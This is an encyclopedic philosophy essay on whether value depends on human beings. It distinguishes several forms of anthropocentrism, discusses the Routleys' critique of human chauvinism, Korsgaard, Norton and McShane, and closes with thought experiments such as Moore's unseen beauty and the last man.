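# Does Value Depend on Human Beings? Anthropocentrism in the Theory of Value

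## What it could mean for value to depend on human beings

Anthropocentrism in the theory of value is the family of views on which goodness and badness depend in some way on human beings. The theory of value, or axiology, is the part of philosophy that asks what is good or bad and what makes it so. Its questions go back to ancient Greece, but environmental ethics made anthropocentrism a regular target of criticism. That field took shape in the early 1970s, when several philosophers concluded that traditional moral theories could not explain what people owe to the rest of nature. McShane (2009), surveying the field in *Environmental Ethics*, describes anthropocentrism as the assumption that human beings and their interests matter morally in their own right, while everything else matters only insofar as it affects them. Many authors use the word differently. Mylius's *Three Types of Anthropocentrism*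 collects ten published definitions, which range from "human chauvinism" to the idea that the nonhuman world exists for the sake of human beings.

Take a forest on an island that no human being has ever seen or ever will see. No ship lands there and no satellite photographs it, and the forest makes no difference to anyone's climate or food. Trees grow and fall, beetles eat the dead wood, birds eat the beetles. Is it good that this forest exists? Somebody who answers "not without human beings" could have any of four claims in mind:

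1. Human attitudes are the source of all value. If the forest is good, that is because human beings approve of it, want it or care about it. This is source anthropocentrism.
2. Only human beings, their lives or their states have value for their own sake. A forest can be useful to people, but this one isn't, so it is worth nothing. This is bearer anthropocentrism.
3. Human nature fixes what is valuable. If humans had evolved as solitary animals, different things would be good. Call this the content claim.
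4. Human beings can judge value only from a human standpoint, with human senses and human concepts. Call this the standpoint claim.

None of these four claims entails another, but people easily infer one from the next, and much of the dispute about anthropocentrism consists of such inferences.

### Why the four claims come apart

Emotivism is a blunt form of source anthropocentrism. It holds that value judgements express the speaker's feelings and state no facts. An emotivist can still value forests as more than mere resources. As O'Neill (1992) argues in *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value*, she can say "hurrah" to whatever she likes, including the existence of rain forests after the human species has died out. Her attitude is the source of the value, and the forest is its object. O'Neill uses this point against critics of environmental ethics who argue that nature contains nothing valuable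 for its own sake, because such value would have to be objective and there are no objective values. Value in nature does not have to be objective, so their argument fails even if they are right that no values are.

Callicott's *Intrinsic Value in Nature* describes a real case of the same combination. Edwin Pister, a California fishery biologist, fought to save the Devil's Hole pupfish, a thumb-sized fish that lives in desert pools and has no use as food or sport. People kept asking him what good it was. For years he tried to answer by naming possible uses, such as what its kidneys might teach doctors, but he finally settled on the reply "What good are you?" Callicott holds that nothing would be valuable without subjects who value things, and that the fish has value for its own sake as soon as someone values it that way, as Pister did.

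The reverse combination is just as coherent. The British philosopher W. D. Ross thought that facts about goodness do not depend on anyone's attitudes, and also that a universe without minds would contain nothing good. Ross's view covers all conscious beings, so it is not quite bearer anthropocentrism, but O'Neill's point still holds if "conscious" is replaced with "human". A person can believe that moral facts are entirely objective and that value happens to be found only in humans.

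The content claim is easier to confuse with the other claims, because "it depends on what we are like" sounds so close to "it depends on what we like". Suppose human nature settles that friendship is good for people. Then friendship is good even for a recluse who doesn't want it, so its value doesn't depend on the recluse's attitudes. The content claim also allows things other than humans to have value. Human nature might be such that people who understand wild places come to value them for their own sake, in which case human nature would fix the content and a forest would bear the value. Conversely, human attitudes could be the source of value even if they varied from person to person and reflected no common nature, since, as O'Neill says, nothing in emotivism dictates what anyone's attitudes must be. And a follower of Kant could hold that only rational beings are ends in themselves and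 that humans are the only rational beings around. All the bearers of value would then be human, but they would be valuable because they were rational, and a rational Martian would qualify on the same terms.

Mylius treats the standpoint claim as close to a truism. Human eyes respond to light between roughly 380 and 800 nanometres and human ears to sound between about 20 hertz and 20 kilohertz, and people have learned everything they know about the world through organs like these. Dingoes are presumably dingo-centred for the same sort of reason. But a human standpoint need not have humans as its object. Astronomers used human eyes to find out that the planets go round the sun. Conversely, a Martian could judge from a Martian standpoint that humans are the only things in the universe worth preserving.

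### Mylius's three types

Mylius instead classifies paradigms, by which he means the sets of assumptions and methods that make a line of thought possible. A paradigm is perceptually anthropocentric if it draws on data from human senses, as every human paradigm does. It is descriptively anthropocentric if it takes human beings as its starting point or measure. It is normatively anthropocentric in the active sense if it contains the assumption that humans are superior, or prescriptions that rest on that assumption. It is normatively anthropocentric in the passive sense if it steers inquiry towards some questions and away from others, as any paradigm that starts from humans will. Perceptual anthropocentrism is roughly the standpoint claim, and the active normative kind includes bearer anthropocentrism. Source anthropocentrism and the content claim fit most naturally under the descriptive heading,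 since neither ranks humans above anything. Mylius illustrates the difference by contrasting the descriptive claim "Only humans have values" with the evaluative claim "only humans have value".

Mylius distinguishes five varieties of descriptive anthropocentrism, most of them harmless in themselves. A human anatomy textbook leaves out other animals. Kant treats the world as filtered through human perception. Pre-Copernican astronomers put the Earth at the center of the universe, and Descartes set humans apart from the rest of nature. The fifth variety, extrapolation, matters most for the theory of value. A researcher studies a capacity as it appears in humans, drops the word "human" from its name, and then concludes that no other creature has it. Mylius suspects that this has happened with valuing. Philosophers worked out the difference between valuing something as a means and valuing it as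 an end by thinking about people, and it is not obvious that the distinction makes sense for a tree's relation to sunlight.

He also makes a stronger claim, that nobody can build a nonanthropocentric ethics inside a descriptively anthropocentric paradigm. If so, the four claims are less independent than they look, because any ethics built on a theory that defines all value in terms of human valuing would have to be human-centred. He gives little argument for this, and Callicott's pupfish looks like a counterexample, since Callicott defines value in terms of human valuing and still concludes that the fish matters for its own sake. One could reply that an ethics based on human valuers is still human-centred, but that reply uses "human-centred" to mean source anthropocentrism again.

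### Two distinctions in goodness

Most of the literature calls the value a thing has for its own sake "intrinsic value", but O'Neill finds three meanings in that phrase: value that is not merely instrumental, value that rests only on a thing's non-relational properties, and value that is independent of anyone's valuing. The standard remedy comes from Korsgaard (1996), who argues in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, that philosophers had conflated two separate contrasts.

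One contrast is between intrinsic value, which a thing has because of its own properties alone, and extrinsic value, which it has at least partly because of its relations to other things. The other is between final value, which a thing has for its own sake, and instrumental value, which it has as a means to something else. Many writers, including Callicott, say "intrinsic" where Korsgaard would say "final". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) also uses "intrinsic" this way, out of respect for tradition, though it concedes that "final" is the better word.

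The two contrasts give four combinations:

| | Someone values it as an end | Someone values it as a means |
|---|---|---|
| It has intrinsic value | A person whom a friend loves for her own sake | A person whom a schemer treats as a mere tool |
| It has extrinsic value | The pen with which Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation, which a curator treasures for itself | Penicillin, which a patient takes to cure an infection |

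The schemer, an example from Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, fills his cell only because the table pairs the value a thing has with the way somebody values it. Those can differ, as when a miser loves money for itself. If both contrasts concern the value a thing really has, the schemer's cell looks empty. A person can have intrinsic value and also be useful, but the usefulness is then a second value. Jastrzębski (2018), in *The Value of the Valuer*, calls a value that is both intrinsic and instrumental self-contradictory, and hardly anyone has defended one. Langton's remedy is to draw both contrasts twice, once for how things have value and once for how people value them. She points out that penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anyone knew of it. That value depended on human bodies but not on any human attitude.

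Lincoln's pen is in the cell that matters most here. The pen is special because of its history, which is a relation to a person and an event, yet the curator doesn't want it for writing. O'Neill gives an environmental example. When the American naturalist John Muir opposed the damming of the Hetch Hetchy valley, he said that wild mountain parks should lack all "marks of man's work". If a wilderness is valuable because it is untouched, its value depends on a relation with human beings, namely their absence. The island forest could also depend on humans for its value, in the rather odd sense that it would lose that value if they arrived.

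Not everyone accepts that anything belongs in this cell. One objection is that relics are valuable only as means. On this view, a dress that belonged to Princess Diana is worth having because it gives its owner an indirect connection with her. That seems wrong about an admirer who treasures the dress itself, and it doesn't explain the value of a wilderness when that value consists in nobody having any contact with it. Another possibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia leaves open, is that all final value rests on intrinsic properties, once we are clear about what sort of thing bears the value.

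### Good, and good for

Vitamins are good for a murderer, but one can accept this and still deny that it is good that the murderer flourishes. "Good for" relates a thing to a being whose interests it serves, while unqualified "good" does not refer to any such being.

Philosophers disagree about whether "good" explains "good for" or the reverse. G. E. Moore, whose *Principia Ethica* (1903) set the terms of the modern debate, thought that "good for her" could only mean either that a thing is good and she has it, or that it is good that she has it. Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, argues that "good for" comes first. A carrot is good for a rabbit because it suits something in the nature of rabbits. If it were simply a good thing that the rabbit has, a carrot would be good for a cat too. Similarly, friendship is good for people but generally not for a solitary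 animal such as a tortoise. Korsgaard also rejects Moore's second reading, because the obvious explanation of why it is good that someone has friends is that friends are good for her. Moore would have rejected that explanation and said that we simply know such things by intuition. His position is consistent, but it doesn't explain why people and tortoises differ.

Korsgaard concludes that whatever is good must be good for someone. This is a strong form of dependence, but not on human beings in particular, because her "someone" includes animals. She holds that value began when life began. The island forest is good for its birds, so on her account it is good for someone even if no human being ever hears of it. Her treatment of rabbits and tortoises also generalises the content claim, since each kind of creature, human beings included, has a nature that helps to determine its own good.

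### Which valuers, and what kind of dependence

A valuer is any being that can value things. "Value depends on valuers" implies "value depends on humans" only if no other beings are valuers, a premise that writers often leave unstated or assume without argument. O'Neill assumes it openly, for convenience. In his central sentence, Callicott refers to valuing subjects, a term that isn't restricted to one species. McShane reports that the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston III nevertheless found Callicott's theory too human-centred, and proposed to count any organism's striving towards its biological goals as a kind of valuing. By that standard there are many valuers on the island. But this makes the notion of valuing very thin, because a root growing towards water then does the same kind of thing as Pister defending his fish. Animals can count as valuers without so broad a standard, since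 a bird can want something and that is enough.

Independence from valuers is also ambiguous. O'Neill separates the claim that value exists where there are no valuers from the stronger claim that one can say what value is without mentioning valuers. The leaves on the island, for example, are green when nobody is there to see them, even if being green just means being such as to look a certain way to someone with normal sight. Value might likewise exist in an unvisited forest but be definable only through the response of a possible visitor. A person can believe that the forest is good without accepting the further claim that its value is detached, meaning that it exists with no relation to any valuer, actual or possible.

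Another distinction is between causal dependence, where humans bring a thing about, and constitutive dependence, where they make it valuable. A pine plantation depends on its planters for its existence, but if it is good because it shelters birds, the planters do not make it good. No human planted the island forest, but if source anthropocentrism is true, human attitudes make it good. An original painting complicates the distinction because its causal history, which a perfect copy would lack, can be part of what is good about it.

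In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen distinguish two meanings of "source of value." It can mean the features that make a thing good, or it can mean whatever makes those features count in its favor. In chess, the position on the board makes a move legal, but only because of the conventions of the game. If human preferences play the part of the conventions, what makes the forest good is still its age, say, or the number of species in it, and someone who wanted to protect it would cite those features rather than anyone's preferences. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen argue that Korsgaard missed this distinction in her early essay when she inferred that because human interest gives our ends their value, that value must be extrinsic. They also note that conventions, unlike preferences, govern only the games of people who have them, whereas people can have preferences about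 situations in which nobody has any. So even source anthropocentrism does not by itself imply that a world without humans would be worthless.

### Why it matters to anyone who wants to maximise value

Value maximisation means choosing whatever brings about the most total value. Under this policy, any loss is acceptable if a gain outweighs it.

*Value Theory* (2014) observes that consequentialism, the view that one ought always to do what has the best outcome, has no content until someone says what is good. If bearer anthropocentrism is true, a maximiser might replace some humans with happier ones, but could never gain by giving up humanity for something else, at least as long as human lives are good on balance. If it is false, animals, forests or other minds count towards the total in their own right, and whether the best outcome includes people is an open question. Source anthropocentrism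 doesn't rule out giving up humanity either. O'Neill's emotivist can prefer a world in which humans never existed, and if she does, a maximiser who took her attitudes as the measure of value would have to agree with her.

Two of the positions above would rule out the calculation. Korsgaard thinks that if everything good is good for someone, it makes no sense to add up goods across individuals, because the sum need not be good for anyone. O'Neill believes that natural things have value independently of human valuing, but denies that this value by itself obliges human beings to do anything; a defender of nature must still show that it contributes to human well-being. A maximiser can accept neither position, because on the maximising view all value counts towards what one ought to do, no matter what has it.

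## The argument that all value comes down to human interests

People often reason that because human beings decide what is valuable, things are valuable only insofar as they serve human beings. *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* (1979), by Richard and Val Routley, sets out this reasoning in order to refute it. The Routleys, who later took the names Richard Sylvan and Val Plumwood, were among the first philosophers to work on environmental ethics. By "human chauvinism" they meant treating everything outside the human species as greatly inferior without sufficient justification. Their main target was the strong form, in which nonhuman things count only insofar as they serve human interests or purposes. Its defenders tended to argue that it was unavoidable because no alternative was coherent.

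The argument has three premises:

- A. Valuers' preference rankings determine what is valuable.
- B. Valuers' interests determine their preference rankings.
- C. Valuers are human beings.
- D. Therefore, human interests determine what is valuable.

The Routleys had never seen anyone state this whole argument openly, but they thought people had it in mind when they said there was no rational alternative to organising everything around human interests. The argument is valid, because if interests determine rankings and rankings determine values, then interests determine values. But "determine" has to mean "determine completely", since a critic of human chauvinism can agree that human interests are one of the things that affect what is valuable.

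Premises A and C together amount to source anthropocentrism, because they make human rankings the source of value. D is close to bearer anthropocentrism, because it leaves nonhuman things with no value beyond their service to people. Only premise B links the two positions.

### Whose rankings?

Premise A first needs revision, because people can prefer what they value less. Someone may prefer an evening of bad television to a great novel and still value the novel more. The Routleys therefore replace preference rankings with the value rankings of "appropriate" valuers, and revise B so that it concerns what determines those value rankings. They accept the revised A.

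Premise C is at best true by accident. Some valuers may not be human, and not every human being is a valuer, since a newborn baby presumably doesn't rank anything. Callicott rested his defence of the pupfish on human valuers, but when other philosophers pressed him, he conceded that at least all vertebrates are conscious and so value things in the widest sense, as Burchett (2014) reports in *Anthropocentrism and Nature*. An accidental truth is also too weak to show that human interests *must* determine value. That conclusion requires that no other kind of creature could value anything.

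A defender can revise C by replacing "human beings" with "persons" or "animals", or can say that valuers are valuers, which nobody will dispute. The conclusion is then that the interests of valuers determine what is valuable. This no longer favours humans, but it still leaves a forest with no value except its usefulness to somebody. The Routleys did not contest the revised premise because they thought the argument failed at B anyway.

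### The parallel with egoism

Psychological egoism is the theory that people always act out of self-interest. Most philosophers think they know what is wrong with it, and the Routleys found it curious that these philosophers accepted an argument of the same form about humanity as a whole.

| Step | Argument for egoism | Argument for human chauvinism |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | People act according to their own preferences | Valuers' rankings determine what is valuable |
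| Interests | Self-interest determines a person's preferences | Valuers' interests determine their rankings |
| Conclusion | People always act out of self-interest | Valuers' interests determine what is valuable |

The mistake is in the middle row. A woman who gives her savings to strangers acts on her own preferences, but those preferences need not be about her own advantage. In the same way, a group can decide its own rankings without favouring itself. Resistance movements and environmental campaigns do this regularly.

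Routley and Routley admit that examples involving all of humanity are harder to find. They suggest that humans have a selfish interest in plentiful oil, electricity and whale meat right now, and that people who advocate restraint have different priorities. But restraint also benefits future humans, so this is a counterexample only if future humans are left out. Pister's fish is a better counterexample, since he wanted to save it whether or not it was useful to people.

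The egoist's standard answer to such cases is that the woman gave her money away because she liked doing it. The corresponding answer about Pister is that he had an interest in knowing that his fish existed. Following the philosopher P. H. Nowell-Smith, the Routleys reply that the egoist uses the word "interest" so broadly that whatever a person values counts as one of her interests simply because she values it. If the word is used this way, B can't be false, but D then amounts to the claim that valuers' values determine what is valuable, which no environmentalist has any reason to deny.

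"Interests" therefore has two readings. If it means advantage, B is false. If it covers everything that valuers care about, B is trivial, and so is the conclusion. The argument looks convincing only to someone who accepts B on the wide reading and then understands D on the narrow one. McShane (2008), in *Convergence, Noninstrumental Value and the Semantics of 'Love'*, gives an example that separates the two meanings. Suppose two asteroids are heading for Earth but will collide and destroy each other on the way. Their collision is in everyone's interest, but nobody takes an interest in them because nobody has heard of them.

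A less trivial defense of B appeals to a theory of well-being. Some philosophers hold that getting what one prefers makes a life go well, so Pister is better off if the fish survives. But this theory doesn't support B, because it makes his interests depend on his preferences, whereas B makes his preferences depend on his interests. Nobody could use the theory to work out what is valuable from what benefits humans, because they would first have to find out what people value.

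The same slip occurs in conservation policy. Hyde (2018), in *Is There a Need for Intrinsic Values in Conservation Biology?*, discusses a 2009 paper in which Justus and colleagues argue that conservation decisions require only instrumental values. They include among these "existence value", the value a species has simply by existing. Hyde replies that people can value the existence of a species that does nothing for them. Its existence is valued *by* them without being of value *for* them, and only value *for* someone is instrumental. Any satisfaction they also get from the species' survival is a further benefit, not their reason for wanting to save it.

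### A third option between use and detachment

Valuers can help determine value without ranking things by their own advantage, as O'Neill's emotivist does when she cheers for rain forests that will outlast humanity. Defenders of the argument sometimes leave out this possibility. They say that value is either determined by human interests or detached, and they reject detached value because it seems mysterious, since it is hard to see how anyone could find out about it without a special moral sense. But B would have to be true for these to be the only options.

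The Routleys' own, more ambitious proposal is that all value corresponds in some way to the preference rankings of ideal valuers, who need not exist. What is valuable could then differ from what all actual human beings prefer, or even from the combined preferences of every person who ever lives. The Routleys use imaginary valuers' rankings of imaginary situations to give the conditions under which a sentence such as "the forest is good" is true, but they deny that the sentence means that some ideal valuer prefers the forest.

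Anyone who wants value to be part of the world in the way that mountains are will think this keeps too much dependence on valuers, and Richard himself moved some distance in that direction. He once found it useful to compare value with colour, as in the case of the island's unseen green leaves. By 1994, Hyde reports, he thought shape was the better comparison, and a thing's shape doesn't depend on how it would appear to anyone. But according to Hyde, he still denied that values are entirely detached from valuers.

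The more serious worry is that the proposal depends on which imaginary valuers count. We can imagine a valuer with almost any ranking, including one who ranks the island forest below a car park. If the appropriate valuers are those who rank things correctly, then the correct ranking is already settled without them, and value doesn't really depend on valuers. If they are simply well informed and consistent, then value does depend on them, but nothing guarantees that they would all agree about the forest. The 1979 paper puts the word "appropriate" in brackets and doesn't explain who qualifies.

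This is a gap in the Routleys' positive theory, but it does little to support the argument they were attacking. Someone who finds ideal valuers too obscure can consider actual valuers instead, and they do not always rank things by their own advantage.

### Winning by definition, and three conditions

A more direct defence of human chauvinism holds, without relying on rankings, that only human beings qualify for value. The quickest version appeals to the meaning of "value". The philosopher Kurt Baier defined a thing's value as its capacity to confer a benefit on someone, and the Routleys took "someone" to cover only humans. They reply that a definition of a word already in use can be wrong, like any other claim. A club for white men can't justify turning people away by citing its membership rules when those rules are what people object to.

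Ordinary language doesn't support the restriction either. Science fiction writers can describe what humans owe to intelligent aliens without contradicting themselves. Value probably has no logical tie to the human species, because a creature with a different anatomy could also have whatever matters morally about human beings.

What remains is the claim that, as a matter of fact, all humans and no other creatures have some trait that matters. The Routleys set three conditions for such a trait:

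1. At least every properly functioning human being must have it, including infants and people whose way of life is nothing like a philosopher's.
2. No nonhuman may have it.
3. It must explain, without circularity, why its possessors may use everything else as a mere instrument.

Rationality is the traditional candidate. If it means the ability to prove theorems and draw conclusions from arguments in language, then a great many humans lack it, so it fails the first condition. If it means solving problems and fitting one's actions to one's goals, then plenty of animals have it, perhaps more obviously than some humans, so it fails the second. On either meaning it fails the third. The Routleys ask why reasoning should be the entry test rather than orienteering or mixing concrete. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a creature that reasons has plans, which other people can wreck, so reasoning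 plausibly affects how one ought to treat it. That explains why wrecking plans is wrong, but it doesn't show that people may do whatever they like to a creature that has none.

Moral responsibility comes closest to meeting the Routleys' conditions, out of the more than thirty traits they list. They fault it only on the first condition, because infants aren't responsible for what they do, and nobody thinks this makes them available for use. They could also have faulted it on the third, because responsibility determines who can have duties and deserve blame, not whether anything can be *owed* to a creature. The Routleys themselves separate these questions later in the paper, where they hold that the duty not to cause suffering extends to any creature that can suffer. The idea that responsibility should settle both questions fits best with social contract theories, on which morality is an agreement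 among parties capable of keeping it. The Routleys reject those theories partly because such theories leave babies, and anyone who declines to join the agreement, dependent on the goodwill of those who do join.

A defender might reply that a baby counts because it belongs to a species whose adults are responsible, though critics could call this speciesism. Otherwise the case for human chauvinism depends on a trait that nobody has yet named. The Routleys tested a long list of candidates and thought it most unlikely that a better one would be found, but they didn't prove that no such trait exists.

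### Why the goal must have value too

According to a purely instrumental theory, to be valuable is to contribute to some goal, such as human welfare. This can sound hard-headed because it seems to avoid the puzzling idea of value for its own sake. The Routleys object that one can ask whether the goal itself is valuable, a point they trace to Aristotle.

If human welfare isn't valuable, then to call a medicine valuable is only to say that it tends to produce a certain human condition, as salt water tends to produce rust. That gives nobody a reason to want the medicine. If welfare is valuable only as a means to something else, the same question arises about that further thing, and the chain has to end somewhere if anything in it is to have value at all. The remaining possibility is that welfare is valuable for its own sake, in which case not all value is instrumental. The Routleys cite John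 Passmore, who held that only instrumental value makes sense and yet explained the special worth of humans by the civilisation they produce.

This is a good argument, but it proves less than an environmentalist might like. As Hyde points out, once everyone has to accept that something has final value, the dispute is over how far that value extends. One can still hold that only human beings have it. Routley and Routley allow that this position is consistent, but complain that it makes the favouritism obvious. They add that any attempt to justify it runs into further trouble. If humans are uniquely valuable because they have some property, they argue, then that property must be valuable for its own sake, so human beings aren't the only things with final value.

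Someone can say that humans matter because they are rational without adding rationality to the list of things that matter, since a feature can make a thing good without being good itself. A patch of red in the right place can make a painting beautiful, though the same patch may be worth nothing on its own. The explanation is still risky for the chauvinist, because any other creature with the same feature would have the same claim to matter.

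### Replies from human-centred theories

One reply is to accept, at least for the sake of argument, that human interests come first, but deny that this is bad for nature. Burchett argues that an ethic centred on humanity as a species, including future generations, would protect the ecosystems on which people depend. He also doubts that people in rich countries currently put human interests first. The world market for pet food and pet care reached 49 billion dollars in 2003, and much of that money came from people who could have helped human strangers instead. Burchett is probably right that human welfare supports a good deal of environmental protection. But his argument supports protecting only what people need, which excludes species they can do without, such as the Devil's Hole pupfish.

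Bryan Norton gives a broader reply in *Ética ambiental y antropocentrismo débil* (2019), a Spanish translation of a paper he published in 1984. He distinguishes two kinds of preference. A felt preference is any human desire or need that a specific experience can satisfy, at least for a while. A considered preference is one that a person would express after careful deliberation, which includes judging that it fits a worldview she has adopted rationally. That worldview contains her scientific beliefs, a metaphysical interpretation of them, and a set of moral and aesthetic ideals. A theory is strongly anthropocentric if it explains all value by the satisfaction of felt preferences. It is weakly anthropocentric if it also allows explanations that refer to the ideals in such a worldview.

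In practice, a strong anthropocentrist has to take people's felt preferences as given, even if they are for cheap timber and large cars. A weak anthropocentrist can argue that people would give up those preferences on reflection, for example because they clash with an ideal of living in harmony with other species. She can also value wild places for helping to form people's values, not only for satisfying the values people already have. Norton thinks her ideals would forbid even the last human being from wantonly destroying other species. His example of an ideal that people live by is the Jain prohibition on killing insects, which he takes to express concern for one's own spiritual development more than for the insects' lives.

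The philosopher Tom Regan had already objected to positions of this kind. He argued that an ideal of treating something well makes no sense unless the thing has value of its own. Norton answers with the example of his neighbour's horse. He can accept that there is a right way to treat the horse purely because his neighbour matters and wants it unharmed. This refutes Regan's general claim, but no neighbour owns the insects, so Norton needs the Jain example to show that an ideal of sparing them can also make sense without their having value of their own. The example partly succeeds, because people who fast for spiritual reasons don't think that the uneaten food is better off, and sparing insects could be a similar discipline. But it doesn't explain why sparing living things should improve a person more than sparing pebbles. The obvious explanation is that insects have lives that can go well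 or badly, which supports Regan's view.

Norton's theory is human-centred, but it isn't the one the A–D argument was meant to support. He imagines a generation that unanimously chooses sterilisation so that it can use up the world's resources without harming any descendants. It is hard to find a human being whose interests suffer, but Norton thinks the choice would still be wrong, because a universe that contains human consciousness is better than one that doesn't. If he is right, even the value of humanity's survival doesn't come down to human interests.

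McShane raised a different difficulty in *Anthropocentrism vs. Nonanthropocentrism* (2007). She granted Norton's claim that human-centred and other ethics would recommend the same policies, but argued that they still differ over how it makes sense to feel about nature. Love, respect and awe, in her view, fit badly with the belief that nature matters only because it serves human interests. Norton replied in *Convergence, Noninstrumental Value and the Semantics of 'Love'* (2008) that he loved wolves and his dog Max, and that his interest in preserving wolves wasn't selfish merely because it was his. He compared his critics to psychological egoists, who explain away every unselfish act to save their theory.

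Norton is right that caring about wolves isn't selfish. But the defence works only if "human interests" includes loving a wolf for what it is, and in that stretched sense B was trivial. McShane replies that she never doubted that anthropocentrists love their dogs, but she thinks that this love conflicts with their theory. If a man claimed to respect a woman but thought that her whole value lay in how well she served men's interests, we would doubt that he respected her, even on a very generous view of what those interests include.

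McShane also asks what weak anthropocentrism would lose if Norton deleted the word "human" from his definitions. We would then have to find out empirically which creatures have preferences of the relevant kind. The issue is again premise C, which Norton's definitions don't resolve. The considered preferences in his definitions are already hypothetical, since he concedes that nobody has ever finished revising their desires to fit a complete worldview. They resemble the rankings of the Routleys' ideal valuers, except that Norton requires the valuers to be human. His aim, however, was to find principles adequate to support the judgements that environmentalists share, not to show that only humans matter, and he left the truth of those principles for another occasion.

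Westeren (2025), in *Preserving value in the face of climate change*, defends human-centred theories of value against the charge that they lead to bad environmental policy. Westeren defines value anthropocentrism as the claim that all value depends on humans, "or other sentient creatures capable of valuing". This is a looser form of source anthropocentrism, and Westeren, like O'Neill, argues that such a view implies almost nothing about which things are valuable. Westeren therefore keeps something like A and a loosened version of C but drops B, where the Routleys located the fault.

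Part of the case is that the alternatives also have problems. Some biocentric theories hold that every organism has a good of its own, and conclude that everyone has a reason to promote it. Westeren's counterexample is the virus that causes COVID-19, which replicates and spreads successfully without giving anyone a reason to help it. This shows that having a good of one's own isn't enough to give others reasons, but not that all value depends on valuers, which Westeren doesn't claim to have proved.

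The rest of the case concerns two policies that environmentalists often oppose for reasons that seem to require value independent of humans. One is assisted migration, in which people move a species that can't reach a suitable habitat by itself as the climate warms. Critics object that this turns a product of nature into a human artefact. The other is solar radiation management, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for instance with particles released into the stratosphere. Critics object that this would leave no part of nature free of deliberate human influence. Westeren finds neither objection compelling but argues that a value anthropocentrist can make both. People may need something larger than themselves, which they did not make, for their lives to make sense, or they may simply value natural processes that nobody controls.

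Westeren does show that a human-dependent theory need not permit harm to the environment. Whether it does in a given case depends on what people value or need. If future generations grew up under an engineered sky and neither minded it nor missed anything, an objection based on their preferences would no longer apply. Westeren could appeal instead to the responses of an idealised human valuer, which wouldn't change with fashion, but would then have to explain what makes a valuer ideal, which the Routleys did not do.

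## Whether a world with no one in it could have value

No human being visits the island forest, but people elsewhere could value it if they heard of it, and its birds benefit from it. Philosophers have tried to find out whether value depends on people or other animals by imagining worlds without them. Some remove everyone who could look at the forest, some remove all feeling, and one removes every other possible person. Anyone who still thinks the forest's existence is good has some reason to believe that its value doesn't depend on what was removed.

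### Beauty that nobody sees

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, held that nothing is good unless it is related to human existence, "or at least to some consciousness or feeling". He granted that people call natural scenes good for their beauty, but he thought nobody would consider it rational to aim at producing natural beauty that no human being could contemplate. Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, presents this passage alongside G. E. Moore's reply in section 50 of *Principia Ethica*.

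Moore, unlike Sidgwick, thought it rational to aim at producing beauty that no human being could ever contemplate. He asked his readers to imagine the most beautiful world they could, with mountains, rivers, trees and sunsets in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest, a single heap of filth. No human being has ever lived in either world or ever could, so nobody will enjoy the one or hate the other. Moore still thought it better for the beautiful world to exist, and thought we would do well to produce it rather than the ugly one if we could. If he was right, Sidgwick's principle is false. But he had no proof, and relied on his readers to prefer the beautiful world even without human spectators.

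Moore later turned this into a general procedure, the method of isolation. To find out whether something has "intrinsic value", by which he meant final value, or value as an end, imagine it existing entirely alone and ask whether its existence would be good. This is a poor test if Korsgaard is right that some things have final value because of their relations to other things. Lincoln's pen, for example, would have no connection to Lincoln if it were the only thing that existed. So failing the test doesn't show that a thing lacks final value, but if unseen beauty passes, its value can't depend on anything else existing, including an observer.

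Even in *Principia Ethica*, Moore called the value of unseen beauty negligible compared with the value of being conscious of beauty, and as Lamb recounts, he later gave up the claim that it had any. In 1912 he wrote that nothing seems to be an intrinsic good unless it contains both feeling and some other form of consciousness. By 1942 he thought that no state of affairs could be good unless someone in it was having an experience, which is close to Sidgwick's view. This change of mind doesn't refute Moore's original argument, but it matters because the argument consisted almost entirely of a reported intuition that Moore, its most famous defender, no longer had.

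Moore's description of the two worlds also raises a problem. He tells readers to fill the beautiful one with whatever they most admire, and the ugly one with whatever is most disgusting "to us". A reader who follows these instructions has to picture the sunsets and the filth and consult her own reactions. She will prefer the sunsets whether or not the beautiful world, unseen, is really better. That world also contains trees, so she may be responding to living things rather than to beauty.

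### A universe with one feeling creature

William James described almost the same situation and drew the opposite conclusion. In "The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life" (1891), he imagined a universe that consists only of physical and chemical facts, with no God and no interested spectator. He thought it would make no sense to call one state of that universe better than another. Once he added a single sentient being, things could be good or bad because that being felt them to be so, and nothing else in the universe could make it wrong. If a second being had different likings, the two might conflict, and no moral fact outside them would settle the conflict.

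James wanted to refute the idea that good and bad belong to some abstract order that would hold even if nobody felt anything, so he needed his readers to agree that nothing matters in a dead universe. Moore needed his readers to agree that it matters which of two universes exists, even if nobody is there to see either. Many people are drawn to both views, probably because Moore mentions sunsets and James mentions chemical facts. But a sunset is a collection of physical and chemical facts, and describing a world differently can't make it better or worse.

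James's first creature doesn't have to be human and could be a lizard that enjoys a warm rock. So even if James is right and Moore is wrong, value came into the world with feeling, long before there were people, and source anthropocentrism is still false.

In a later passage, James asked readers to imagine the world without any of the emotions it inspires in them. No part of it would then seem more important than any other, and he concluded that its value comes from the spectator's mind. This doesn't follow, because a person without emotions would notice no value whether emotions create it or only detect it, as sight detects mountains. In *Value in Nature and the Nature of Value*, Rolston (1994) quotes this passage and responds with the testimony of astronauts who saw the Earth rise over the Moon and found it precious. They did not feel that they were projecting anything onto it. But they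 were spectators with their emotions intact, so their experience can't settle the question either.

### The last man

In Richard Routley's 1973 example, one man has survived the collapse of the world system. Before he dies, he kills every animal and plant he can, painlessly, "as at the best abattoirs". Routley thought this was plainly wrong.

He was arguing against a principle that he found at the core of Western ethics and called the freedom principle. Under it, people may do as they wish, provided they don't harm others and aren't likely to harm themselves irreparably. As Lamb sets out the argument, if the freedom principle is true, the last man is permitted to do what he does. But he isn't permitted to do it, so the principle is false.

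The wrongness of the last man's act does not yet establish anything about value. Lamb points out that Routley's original paper never mentions value for its own sake, and that the idea came in only when Richard and Val Routley expanded the paper for publication in 1980. There they used the same example against a second principle, that things have value only if they are useful to human beings, of concern to them, or products of their labour and ingenuity. The example counts against this principle only if the act is wrong *because* it destroys things that are valuable in their own right, and someone can condemn the last man while rejecting that explanation.

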